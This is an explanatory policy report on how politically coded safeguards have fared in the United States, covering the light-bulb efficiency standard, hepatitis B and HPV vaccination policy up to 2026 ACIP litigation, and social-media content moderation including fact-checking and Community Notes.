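By 2010 conservative broadcasters and activists were attacking the standard as a ban on the ordinary light bulb. Upton, who wanted to become chairman of the House energy committee, promised that year to reconsider his own provision. In July 2011 a bill to repeal the standard won a House majority of 233 to 193, with almost all its support from Republicans, but it failed because the procedure required two-thirds. That December Republicans won a clause in a spending law that barred the Department of Energy from using its money to enforce the standard, and Congress renewed the clause for years.

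The standard thus remained legally binding but was much weaker in operation. It did well anyway. The large manufacturers had already converted their factories and opposed repeal, partly because they feared competition from cheap imported bulbs that didn't comply. LED prices also fell quickly. The share of American households using LEDs for most or all of their indoor lighting rose from 4 percent in 2015 to 47 percent in 2020, though some of those households would have switched without any standard.

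Manufacturers did not defend the 2007 law's stricter second stage, which would have removed halogen bulbs from the market in 2020, much as the utilities had defended their existing mercury limits but not the carbon rules. The first Trump administration declined to apply the second stage in 2019, with the support of the manufacturers' trade association. Biden's Department of Energy imposed it in 2022. In February 2025 Trump told the EPA to return to his earlier light-bulb policy, although the Department of Energy is the agency in charge. The underlying energy law generally forbids that department from weakening an efficiency standard once it has set one.

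Political coding seems to be why this safeguard lost its sponsor's support and its enforcement money within four years, even though a Republican president had signed it. The comparison isn't perfect, because some of the opposition would probably have appeared anyway. The first deadline was approaching in 2011, and shoppers were about to notice the higher price of the new bulbs. But the bulbs repaid their extra cost through lower electricity bills, and the price of the alternatives was falling, so cost alone is a weak explanation for why so many Republicans turned against a law their party had helped to write.

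## How have vaccine safeguards fared?

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) can both spread through sex and cause cancer, mainly of the liver and the cervix respectively. Hepatitis B vaccination became routine for American babies in the 1990s with little public argument, but HPV vaccination set off a political fight within months of the vaccine's approval in 2006. The similarities between the viruses make this comparison one of the closest things to a natural experiment on political coding.

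### Two routes to the doctor's office

Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, attributes the difference to how each vaccine reached the public. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) endorsed the hepatitis B vaccine for all children. State health officials then added it to the required school shots, mostly through routine guidelines rather than legislative votes. Parents usually heard about it first from their pediatrician.

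Merck, which makes the HPV vaccine Gardasil, sought fast-track approval for a vaccine for girls only, then paid for a national campaign to persuade legislatures to require it for school. Kahan argues that Merck wanted to dominate the market before a rival vaccine arrived. He estimates that without the fast track, regulators would have approved both vaccines for boys and girls three years later, and insurance and public programs would have made them widely available without mandates. Instead, many parents first heard of the vaccine through news stories about legislators, 11-year-old girls and sex.

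By 2000, nine years after the CDC recommended the hepatitis B vaccine, about 90 percent of American toddlers had received it. Coverage stayed near that level throughout the HPV debate. Kahan reports that only 33 percent of adolescent girls and 7 percent of boys had completed the HPV series by 2013, although the CDC did not recommend it for boys until 2011.

Nearly every state came to require hepatitis B vaccination for school or child care. Only Virginia, where Merck was planning a factory, and the District of Columbia adopted HPV vaccine mandates early. Texas's Republican governor, Rick Perry, ordered a mandate in 2007, but the legislature overturned it. New Mexico's legislature passed one, but the Democratic governor, Bill Richardson, vetoed it. Politicians did not split consistently along party lines, even though women's groups lobbied for mandates and conservative religious groups lobbied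 against them.

Kahan's explanation rests on *identity-protective cognition*, people's tendency to adopt the beliefs about risk that distinguish their own group, because dissent could damage their ties to it. This requires only some sign of which kind of people are on each side, even if no politician has endorsed either.

In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010) tested the idea on 1,538 American adults in 2007. A questionnaire placed each person on two scales, one from hierarchical (favoring traditional roles and ranks) to egalitarian, and one from individualist to communitarian. Everyone rated the risks and benefits of vaccinating all girls against HPV. Before rating them, one group read no arguments and a second read a short argument for each side. A third, much larger group read the same two arguments, each under a photograph of a fictional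 professor and a list of his books. Titles such as *The War on American Manhood* or *People Before Profit!* indicated the professor's values.

The table gives the study's estimates for two typical people with opposing outlooks. Higher scores on the four-point scale mean the person saw more risk relative to benefit.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian | Gap |
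|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no named source | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each argument from the expected kind of expert | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The same arguments with the experts swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

The gap more than tripled when people read the arguments, and it widened further when each argument came from an expert whose cultural values were typical of that side. It shrank to its original size when the traditionalist professor defended the vaccine and the egalitarian one attacked it.

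The swap did not make people more favorable to the vaccine on average, though. It reassured the hierarchical individualists as much as it worried the egalitarian communitarians. The statistical model assumes this symmetry, so real people might respond differently. But a health agency that recruits an unexpected spokesperson should ask how its existing supporters will react if its opponents do the same.

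Reading a debate also raised perceived risk across the whole sample, from 2.31 to 2.81, a larger change than the gap it created between people with the two outlooks. A public fight may therefore reduce support for a vaccine on every side. However, the experiment measured beliefs rather than vaccinations, and people's values and the choice of expert together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in the third group. Parents also have a strong reason to get a vaccine decision right, because a mistake could hurt their child.

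### Other reasons for the difference

Babies can get the hepatitis B vaccine during their frequent routine doctor visits. The HPV vaccine was expensive and originally required three doses at an age when many children see a doctor once a year or less. Hepatitis B also passes from mother to baby and between household members, so doctors could explain the vaccine without discussing a child's future sex life.

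Age doesn't fully explain the HPV vaccine's low uptake, because uptake of other vaccines for preteens was much higher. In 2012 about 85 percent of teenagers had received the tetanus and whooping cough booster, and 74 percent had received the meningitis vaccine. But each needed only one dose at that age, and many states required the booster for school. The HPV vaccine's low uptake could therefore reflect the lack of a mandate as much as beliefs about the vaccine, although Kahan attributes the lack of a mandate to the controversy as well.

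Hepatitis B vaccination also drew some controversy. A House subcommittee held a hearing on its safety in May 1999. That July, federal health officials and pediatricians advised delaying the first dose for most newborns until manufacturers removed a mercury-based preservative. Coverage recovered, which suggests that a vaccine can survive some bad publicity if neither political party opposes it.

Rhode Island provides a small test of Kahan's account. In 2015 its health department added the HPV vaccine to the school requirements by regulation, for both boys and girls. Some parents protested, but the rule survived, and the state's HPV vaccination rate is among the highest in the country. This fits Kahan's account, but the rate was already high before the rule, partly because the state supplied vaccines free and offered them in schools.

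Nationally, 61 percent of teenagers were up to date on HPV vaccination in 2023. Some of the increase came from the CDC's 2016 decision to cut the number of doses from three to two for younger adolescents. Still, the early controversy evidently did not determine the vaccine's long-term prospects. Kahan and Asheley Landrum set out the comparison again in a 2017 chapter called *A Tale of Two Vaccines*. By then, the comparison looked like a lesson in how to keep politics out of vaccination.

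### COVID-19 and the childhood vaccines

Donald Trump's Republican administration paid for the rapid development of the COVID-19 vaccines, and the first Americans received them in December 2020, while he was still president. When Trump recommended the vaccines at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed him. In a KFF survey the next month, 90 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said they had received at least one dose.

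Joe Biden announced vaccine mandates for large employers in September 2021, and dislike of compulsion probably hardened Republican opposition. But the partisan gap was already wide that spring, so the mandates can't have created it. The gap had serious consequences. Jacob Wallace and colleagues found that, once all adults in Ohio and Florida could get the vaccine, the excess death rate there was 43 percent higher among registered Republicans than among registered Democrats.

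The division then spread to vaccines that had been in use for decades. In 2019, 20 percent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that parents should be able to refuse the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine for children in public schools, even if that put others at risk. When KFF asked the same question in December 2022, 44 percent of Republicans agreed, while Democrats' views had barely changed. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who considered childhood vaccination extremely important fell from 52 percent in 2019 to 26 percent in 2024, while the share of Democrats fell from 67 to 63 percent.

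Behavior changed much less. The share of kindergartners with both MMR doses fell from about 95 percent in 2019–20 to 92.5 percent in 2024–25. School requirements are probably one reason, because a parent with mild doubts may find it easier to vaccinate their child than to apply for an exemption. If so, loosening those requirements could have a larger effect now than it would have had in 2019.

Kahan warned in 2013 against describing vaccine refusal as part of the same "distrust in science" as doubts about evolution and climate change. Hardly anyone then saw childhood vaccines as a party issue, and he feared that linking them to existing party disputes would make them one. Commentators who ignored the warning may have done some harm, but the pandemic seems a likelier cause of the party divide that followed, because it tied vaccines to arguments about school closures, mandates and the authority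 of public health officials.

### The committee behind the schedule

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, has advised on vaccines since 1964. Its work groups review the evidence, the full committee votes in public, and the CDC director adopts, changes or rejects the result. The Justice Department's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) lists the main legal consequences that Congress has attached to those votes: private insurers and Medicaid must cover vaccines that ACIP recommends, veterans' benefits follow its schedule, and the federal Vaccines for Children program buys from a list that ACIP establishes. That program serves about half of American children.

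ACIP can't require anyone to get vaccinated. States decide which shots a child needs for school, although many consult ACIP's recommendations. The statutes give the committee's decisions legal force but leave its membership largely to the health secretary. A hostile secretary can therefore change what insurers must cover without Congress repealing any law.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines whom Trump chose as health secretary, removed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in June 2025 and appointed replacements. He cited conflicts of interest and the need to restore public trust. His department also justified the removals on the grounds that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and that Trump could not otherwise have chosen a majority until 2028.

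On 5 December 2025 the new committee voted 8 to 3 to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B shot. Babies would still get one if their mothers had tested positive or had not had their status confirmed. Other parents would decide with a doctor, and if they skipped the birth dose, the committee suggested waiting at least two months.

Trump signed a memorandum the same day telling the health department to compare the American schedule with those of other developed countries. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11, without a vote by ACIP. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical groups were already suing over Kennedy's changes to COVID-19 vaccine advice and added the new schedule to their case, as CIDRAP's *Vaccine lawsuit against Kennedy could reach Supreme Court* reports. A coalition of states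 also sued, according to JURIST's *State coalition sues Trump administration over reversal of childhood vaccine recommendations*.

On 16 March, Judge Brian Murphy of the federal district court in Massachusetts suspended the January schedule, the new committee's votes and 13 of its 15 appointments. He reasoned that the CDC's leaders could not revise the schedule without ACIP, because Congress had tied insurance and Medicaid coverage to the committee's recommendations (Medical Economics, 2026). On the appointments, he found that Kennedy had probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such panels to be fairly balanced, and had skipped the screening that earlier members went through.

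These were preliminary findings about procedure. They kept the older recommendations in force, including the hepatitis B birth dose, but left ACIP with too few members to hold a vote. Reuters' *COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo* (2026) reported in April that it was unclear whether insurers would cover some newly approved vaccines. ACIP usually votes on flu vaccines in early summer, but in June the Justice Department told the appeals court that no newly licensed or reformulated vaccine for flu, COVID-19 or respiratory syncytial virus could join the schedule until the committee could act.

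The government appealed only the decision on the appointments. A win would let Kennedy rebuild the committee, which could then adopt the shorter schedule through the proper procedure. His lawyers argue that an appointment harms nobody until the CDC adopts a recommendation, and that a court should not vet advisers one by one. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said it was hard to tell what harm the block on the appointees was meant to address (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). ACIP had not met since the March ruling and had canceled two meetings.

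The government said it could not simply appoint new members, because the court might block them too. But Murphy had objected to unqualified and unbalanced appointments, so a more conventional panel would presumably have had a better chance.

A second panel, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, is in a similar state. It last met in September 2024 and has no members left because all their terms have expired. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reports that members used to serve staggered four-year terms, which gave the committee continuity between administrations. That continuity depended on filling seats as terms expired. In July 2026 the health department broadened the committee's remit to include alternatives to vaccination, such as dietary supplements.

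### What happened to the quiet vaccine

Trump has tried twice more to change the schedule, both times by executive order. The first order, in May 2026, told the CDC and ACIP to align it with other countries' schedules. In CIDRAP's *Trump executive order directs CDC to 'realign' childhood vaccine recommendations*, the health communicator Jess Steier said the order's immediate effect was rhetorical because ACIP could not meet. The second, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), set out a list of recommendations on 10 August without waiting for the committee. AJMC's *Trump Childhood Vaccine Order* (2026) describes it as a possible way around the litigation. But the order doesn't obviously change what insurers have to cover, because a presidential list is not an ACIP recommendation.

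The August list recommends HPV vaccination for all children, but hepatitis B vaccination only for high-risk groups or after a discussion between parents and a doctor.

This outcome is the reverse of what each vaccine's history would suggest, and Kennedy had helped organize lawsuits against Merck over Gardasil, its HPV vaccine. The administration's stated criterion may explain this. It kept the vaccines that every country in its comparison recommends, and a few of those countries, including Denmark, don't give hepatitis B vaccine to all babies. On this reading, the old controversy over the HPV vaccine didn't matter. By 2025 the childhood schedule as a whole had taken on a political meaning, so a vaccine's lack of past controversy gave it little protection.

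The hepatitis B vaccine may also have suffered from having drawn so little public attention. Trump argued in September 2025 that newborns don't need it because the virus is sexually transmitted. The medical answer is that a baby infected at birth has roughly a 90 percent chance of lifelong infection, that some infected mothers are never tested or get a wrong result, and that relatives can pass on the virus. Few parents had ever needed to hear this. Hospital records suggest that parents were changing their minds months before the committee voted, while the official recommendation was still the same, with the share of newborns getting the birth dose falling from about 84 percent in early 2023 to 73 percent in August 2025.

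This doesn't mean a louder introduction would have served the hepatitis B vaccine better. The HPV vaccine had a louder introduction, and seven years later two-thirds of girls were not fully vaccinated. The hepatitis B vaccine was widely used for more than thirty years, and new infections among American children fell by about 99 percent in that time. Those children stay protected whatever the CDC recommends next, but about 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, and each of them has to be protected in turn. Kahan's account holds up as advice on introducing a safeguard, but it gives much less guidance on defending one after a national leader has decided to attack it.

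### The argument for a shorter schedule

Supporters of the changes say US vaccine recommendations had diverged from those of comparable countries. According to the White House order, the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any of them, and more than twice as many doses as some European nations. Most of those countries keep vaccination rates high through trust and education rather than mandates. If Americans lost faith in health officials during the pandemic, a shorter list of the most important vaccines might restore some of it. The order also says families who want the other vaccines will still be able to get them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) presents the changes as giving parents more information and options.

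The international comparison is weaker than it first appears. A list of vaccines that all peer countries recommend leaves out any vaccine that even one country omits, including those the rest consider essential. Germany, France, Italy, Britain and Canada all include hepatitis B in their childhood schedules. France and Italy also require it by law. They expanded their mandates in 2017 and 2018 because voluntary uptake was too low. Denmark recommends fewer vaccines, but it has free universal health care and reliable prenatal testing, so it is less likely to miss a mother with hepatitis B.

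The argument about trust is harder to settle. Some parents may find a shorter schedule more credible, but others could take the removal of a vaccine as evidence that it was never safe. How the change is made also matters, because a schedule that changes with the president's party is unlikely to keep both parties' trust for long.

The August order also advises giving each vaccine at a separate visit, and splitting the MMR vaccine into three shots once separate versions are available in the United States. Trump said the vaccines could be "quite lethal" together (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Adds Flexibility to Childhood Vaccine Schedule in Attempt to Combat Autism*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls his theory about spacing out shots discredited, and Scientific American's *Trump issues executive order aimed at rewriting childhood vaccine schedule* (2026) notes that decades of research have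 found the combined vaccine safe and effective. Separate visits would leave children unprotected for longer and add appointments that parents might miss.

### States choose sides

Several Democratic-led states began replacing federal advice before the new schedule appeared. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint vaccine recommendations, and a group of northeastern states did the same. Fifteen Democratic governors, including Guam's, announced a wider public health alliance in October. California also changed its laws so that coverage no longer depends on ACIP's decisions, using the committee's January 2025 recommendations as a baseline. By early 2026, more than 20 states had said they would not follow the CDC's shorter schedule, and many turned to the AAP's instead.

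Insurers also promised to maintain coverage. In September 2025 their main trade association, AHIP, said that until the end of 2026 its members would keep covering every vaccine ACIP had recommended as of that month. Vaccines are cheap compared with hospital stays, so insurers had a commercial reason to do this. But the promise is voluntary and temporary, and it doesn't bind the government programs that cover many of the poorest children. Replacing the Vaccines for Children program would be expensive for a state acting alone.

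The health department cut off the AAP's federal grants, and in January 2026 a judge ordered the department to stop, finding that it had probably acted in retaliation for the group's advocacy on vaccines and gender-affirming care, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Barred From Ending Pediatric Group's Funding for Now* (2026). Pediatricians were the neutral messengers in Kahan's account of hepatitis B, but the more their professional body has to fight one party's administration in court, the harder it becomes for that party's voters to see it as neutral.

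Some Republican-led states have instead moved to end vaccine requirements. Idaho passed a law in 2025 that bars schools and businesses from requiring vaccines. That September, Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced a plan to end all of Florida's school vaccine mandates. The health department can drop the hepatitis B and chickenpox requirements by itself because it created them by rule, but only the legislature can change the measles and polio requirements, which are set by statute. Adopting the hepatitis B requirement by rule had avoided a public fight, but it also made the requirement easier to remove.

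Republican opposition to mandates is recent and incomplete. For decades, Mississippi and West Virginia had some of the country's strictest school vaccine requirements, with no religious exemptions. A federal court made Mississippi allow them in 2023. West Virginia's Republican governor, Patrick Morrisey, ordered religious exemptions in January 2025, but two months later the state's heavily Republican House of Delegates voted 56 to 42 against a bill to put them into law. The White House's August order directs the attorney general to support lawsuits against state mandates that conflict with parental rights or religious freedom.

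Vaccine exemption rates differ widely between states. In 2024–25 about 3.6 percent of American kindergartners had an exemption from at least one required vaccine, a record. In Idaho the figure was about 15 percent, and fewer than 80 percent of kindergartners there had both MMR doses. Measles spreads so easily that a community needs roughly 95 percent coverage to prevent outbreaks.

The United States had more than 2,200 confirmed measles cases in 2025, the most since 1992, and three people died. The 2026 count passed 1,000 before the end of February. Party politics is only part of the cause. The largest outbreak of 2025 began in a Mennonite community in West Texas where many families had avoided vaccination for years. Canada had more than 5,000 cases that year, with about an eighth of the American population and no comparable change in federal vaccine policy.

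## How have content-moderation safeguards fared?

Social-media companies write most of their own rules about what people may post, so a new president can't repeal them. Many of their measures against misinformation disappeared anyway between 2022 and 2025, along with research groups and federal offices that did related work. Over the same period, the companies kept searching for images of child sexual abuse, and Congress passed a law against sharing intimate images without the subject's consent.

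The same companies ran safeguards against child sexual abuse images and against misinformation, which makes the two easier to compare than a carbon limit and a vaccine schedule. But possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime, while the First Amendment protects most false statements. Measures against misinformation would therefore have been easier to challenge even if neither party had taken a side.

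### Fact-checkers, researchers and federal offices

Facebook began paying outside fact-checkers in December 2016, after complaints that false stories had spread widely before that year's election. The fact-checkers chose popular posts and rated their accuracy. Facebook then labeled the false ones and showed them to fewer people, but usually left them up. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Facebook started removing some false health claims in 2018, and YouTube said in 2019 that it would not let channels that promoted anti-vaccine messages earn advertising money.

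With support from both parties, the federal government built defenses against foreign propaganda. In December 2016, Barack Obama signed a bipartisan measure that gave this job to the State Department's Global Engagement Center. The FBI formed a Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017, and in 2018 Donald Trump signed the law that created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems.

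In 2020 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research lab, joined the University of Washington and two other organizations in the Election Integrity Partnership. The partnership's analysts looked for rumors about voting and reported some of them to the platforms. By the partnership's count, platforms labeled, removed or restricted 35 percent of the web addresses it reported. CISA also forwarded reports of election rumors to platforms until mid-2022, typically stating that it would not reward or punish a company for its decision.

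A month before the 2020 election, several platforms suppressed a news story based on files from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son. They believed Russian hackers were behind the story, but the laptop was genuine. After the election, the platforms acted against posts that questioned the result, and in January 2021 Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump. Conservatives had complained of bias for years, and two House committees held hearings about it in 2018, but the decisions of 2020 and 2021 probably did more than anything else to make "censorship" a central Republican cause.

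### The censorship charge in Congress and the courts

Republicans won the House in 2022 and set up a subcommittee under Jim Jordan of Ohio to investigate, among other things, contacts between officials and platforms. The subcommittee demanded documents from companies, universities and individual researchers. America First Legal, a group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued people and institutions behind the Election Integrity Partnership on behalf of two users after platforms restricted their posts.

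The Stanford Internet Observatory ran up large legal bills. Its founding director left in late 2023, and in June 2024 news reports said that Stanford was winding the lab down and that the lab would do no more election research. Stanford denied dismantling it and said its child safety work would continue. In December 2023 the lab had reported finding child sexual abuse images in a public data set used to train image generators, and that research drew no comparable attack. The election and child safety research shared a university and much of the same staff, so their different outcomes are some of the better evidence that political coding mattered.

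The lawsuit against the researchers failed in July 2026. Judge Terry Doughty, a Trump appointee who had ruled against the Biden administration in a related case, found no evidence that the researchers had reported the first plaintiff's posts to Facebook. They had filed 19 reports involving the second plaintiff's website, but these didn't show that reporting had led to any restriction, and the platform sometimes replied that the content broke no rule. By the time of the ruling, the research the plaintiffs objected to had largely stopped. Mike Masnick, a technology writer who strongly opposed the suit, notes that many of the researchers had cut back their work or changed jobs.

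The larger case was *Murthy v. Missouri*. Missouri, Louisiana and five social-media users accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections, and lower courts ordered the officials to stop. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that order 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. To win such an order, they had to show that a particular official was likely to cause a particular platform to restrict one of them in the future. But Facebook had announced tougher COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it, and platforms had refused some of the officials' requests.

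The majority accepted that officials had influenced some decisions but did not rule on whether their pressure was constitutional. The three dissenters endorsed the trial judge's description of "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", as the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* notes.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed an order against federal censorship. His Justice Department took over the defense of *Missouri v. Biden*, though it agreed with much of the complaint. It settled the case in March 2026 and said the settlement carried out Trump's order (Justice Department, 2026). The Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* explains that the court order bars the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA from threatening five platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. Officials may still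 share information with the platforms and say publicly that a post is wrong.

This protection is narrower than the announcements suggest. According to Particle.news' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*, it covers only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states. It doesn't bind the White House, whose officials had sent the platforms some of the most aggressive messages in the case. But the decree lasts ten years, so it will still be in force under the presidents elected in 2028 and 2032. An administration that removes a safeguard can thus make it harder for its successors to restore it.

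Trump's administration also closed most of the federal offices that dealt with foreign influence or false claims about elections.

| Office | What happened |
|---|---|
| Disinformation Governance Board, Homeland Security | Biden's administration paused it three weeks after announcing it in 2022, then closed it |
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Congress let its authority expire in December 2024, and the State Department closed its successor in April 2025 |
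| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | The attorney general disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Election misinformation work, CISA | The agency halted it and put staff on leave in February 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, US intelligence | The director of national intelligence announced in August 2025 that she would wind it down |

Republicans had supported several of these offices when they opened, and foreign governments were still trying to influence American elections. The offices seem to have become politically coded because of the domestic dispute over what Americans could post. Biden's administration gave up the Disinformation Governance Board after Republican objections, before the presidency changed parties.

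### Why removal divides the parties

The parties might disagree about removing false posts only because they disagree about which posts are false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) tested this on 1,120 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021, in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*. Each person saw two false headlines, one aligned with their own party's views and one aligned with the other party's. The researchers told participants that fact-checkers had established that both were false.

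| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| I would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Some people didn't believe the fact-checkers and rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate. But the gap was just as wide among people who agreed that a headline was false, so disagreement about facts can't explain most of it.

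Republicans were as reluctant to remove false headlines that favored Democrats as those that favored Republicans, so they weren't just protecting their own party's falsehoods. Democrats were somewhat less consistent. They wanted to remove 75 percent of the headlines that favored Republicans and 64 percent of those that favored Democrats, although well over half of that difference arose because they were more inclined to believe the headlines that favored their own party.

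Appel and colleagues suggest that the gap between the parties could come from deeper values or from cues from party leaders. Their survey can't separate the two, but older polling suggests that cues played a large part. In 2018, 40 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that the government should restrict false information online, even at some cost to free expression. By 2021, the figures were 65 and 28 percent. Basic values rarely change that much in three years. The safeguard became politically coded mainly because Democratic support grew, though Republican support also fell.

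Removing harmful misinformation still had broad support when people judged specific cases. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva et al., 2023) found that respondents chose to remove posts denying the Holocaust 71 percent of the time, posts denying election results 69 percent, anti-vaccine posts 66 percent and posts denying climate change 58 percent.

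A neutral rule can also become politically coded if one side breaks it more often. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh 2024) examines 9,000 Twitter users who posted about the 2020 election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group. Before the election, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites as the Biden group, whether professional fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites.

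The study shows that unequal suspensions are not enough to prove bias, but not that Twitter was unbiased. Linking to a low-quality news site wasn't itself grounds for suspension, and the study could not determine why each account was suspended. In January 2021 Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy movement, which may explain part of the gap in suspensions.

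Health rules had a similar effect. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" in 2025, a group of researchers replied that the platforms' COVID-19 rules did not target political content. In Tech Policy Press' *Scientists respond to FTC inquiry into tech censorship*, they explain that vaccine skeptics had increasingly described refusal as a civil right, a message that fits conservative politics. Enforcement therefore fell mostly on people who increasingly identified with one political side.

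### The free-speech objection

The platforms made serious mistakes, some on matters of great public interest. They suppressed the Hunter Biden laptop story shortly before a presidential election. The FBI, which had held the laptop since December 2019, had warned them to expect a Russian leak of hacked material. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made, then reversed the policy as scientists and officials began to take a laboratory origin more seriously. The *British Medical Journal*'s editors publicly protested after a fact-checker labeled its article about problems in a vaccine trial. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated in January 2025 that one or two of every ten posts it removed might not have broken its rules.

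Opponents argue that such errors are inevitable when companies enforce an official view of a subject that scientists are still studying. If a platform hides dissent, officials are less likely to find out that they are wrong. Informal pressure can also be worse than a law. A White House official complaining to Facebook about a post wrote, "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection", while others publicly raised the possibility of new antitrust rules. A company under that kind of pressure has little reason to defend a user's post. The user may never learn who asked for the removal, so they can't prove it in court, which is roughly what happened to the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

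Defenders reply that the companies had their own reasons to moderate and often did so before any official asked. A list of bad decisions also doesn't show how often fact-checkers were wrong. Meta's estimate covers removals of every kind, while fact-checking mostly led to labels and lower visibility. Leaving false medical advice up can also harm people.

The free-speech objection to content moderation is strongest against threats from officials and outright removal, and much weaker against labels, which add speech, and researchers, who had no power over the platforms. Yet labels and election research disappeared along with the practices that were harder to defend.

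### What Meta gave up willingly

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking program. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reports that the company also dropped restrictions on some criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people. Meta would stop scanning most new posts for minor violations, but keep its automated searches for child sexual exploitation, terrorism, drugs and fraud.

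Meta had good reason to fear Trump. In a 2024 book, he threatened Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with life in prison if he interfered in the election. When a reporter asked whether Meta's moderation changes were a response to his threats, Trump said "probably". But Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* gives a second motive, Meta's frustration with the high error rates of its own systems.

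Platforms had been cutting back on moderation for years before Trump's return. Zuckerberg said in 2020 that Facebook shouldn't be the arbiter of truth. Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation policy in November 2022, a month after Elon Musk bought the company. In June 2023, YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 election, and Meta relaxed its COVID-19 rules. Joe Biden was president in 2022 and 2023, so fear of the White House can't explain those changes, though Republican investigations in Congress may have contributed. Moderation was expensive and unpopular, and the companies had probably wanted to do less of it.

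Fact-checking is harder to classify. Meta at first ended it only in the United States, which suggests that American politics was the reason. But in September 2026 it began testing a replacement in 16 Latin American countries and suggested that its work with fact-checkers elsewhere could end (Bell 2026, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America*). Meta may have started in the country where dropping the program would please the incoming president, then continued because it had never much liked the program. If so, the election influenced the timing and the public explanation more than the outcome. The looser rules on immigrants and transgender people seem more closely tied to the election, because they matched Trump's campaign and did nothing to correct mistaken fact-checks.

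### Community Notes

Meta's replacement is Community Notes, which Twitter began testing in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, before Musk owned it. Volunteers write short notes on posts that they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. A simple majority vote would favor whichever political side had more volunteers, so the software looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. It models each rating roughly like this:

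rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Software at X (formerly Twitter) estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without asking their party. If one side likes a note and the other dislikes it, the software attributes the split to viewpoint, and its estimate of the note's general appeal stays low. If both sides like the note, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so the estimate rises. X shows a note to all users once the estimate passes a set threshold.

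Crowdsourcing has a weakness when volunteers choose what to check. Martel (2024) cites evidence that groups of ordinary people can identify misinformation accurately, but that these volunteers are more likely to flag posts from the other party.

Requiring both sides to agree that a note is helpful doesn't make the results politically even. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes that volunteers proposed on X between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60 percent concerned posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that both sides found helpful, the share was 70 percent, or 2.3 times as many as for Democrats. Republicans did not post more than Democrats overall. A surplus of Democratic volunteers can't easily explain the result either, because requiring agreement should then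 have narrowed the gap, but the gap widened.

Community Notes may attract the same charge of bias as fact-checking did. Musk complained in February 2025 that governments and traditional media were gaming the notes.

The requirement for agreement also makes notes scarce and slow. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that only about 10 percent of proposed notes on X get published. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimates that a note cuts later reposts by about 46 percent, but reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12 percent, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

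Meta says its Community Notes program has 1.4 million contributors and has produced more than 50,000 notes since it began in the United States, or about one for every 28 contributors. But more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026. Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026) reports that only 3 percent of the content debunked by the news agency AFP also received a note on Instagram.

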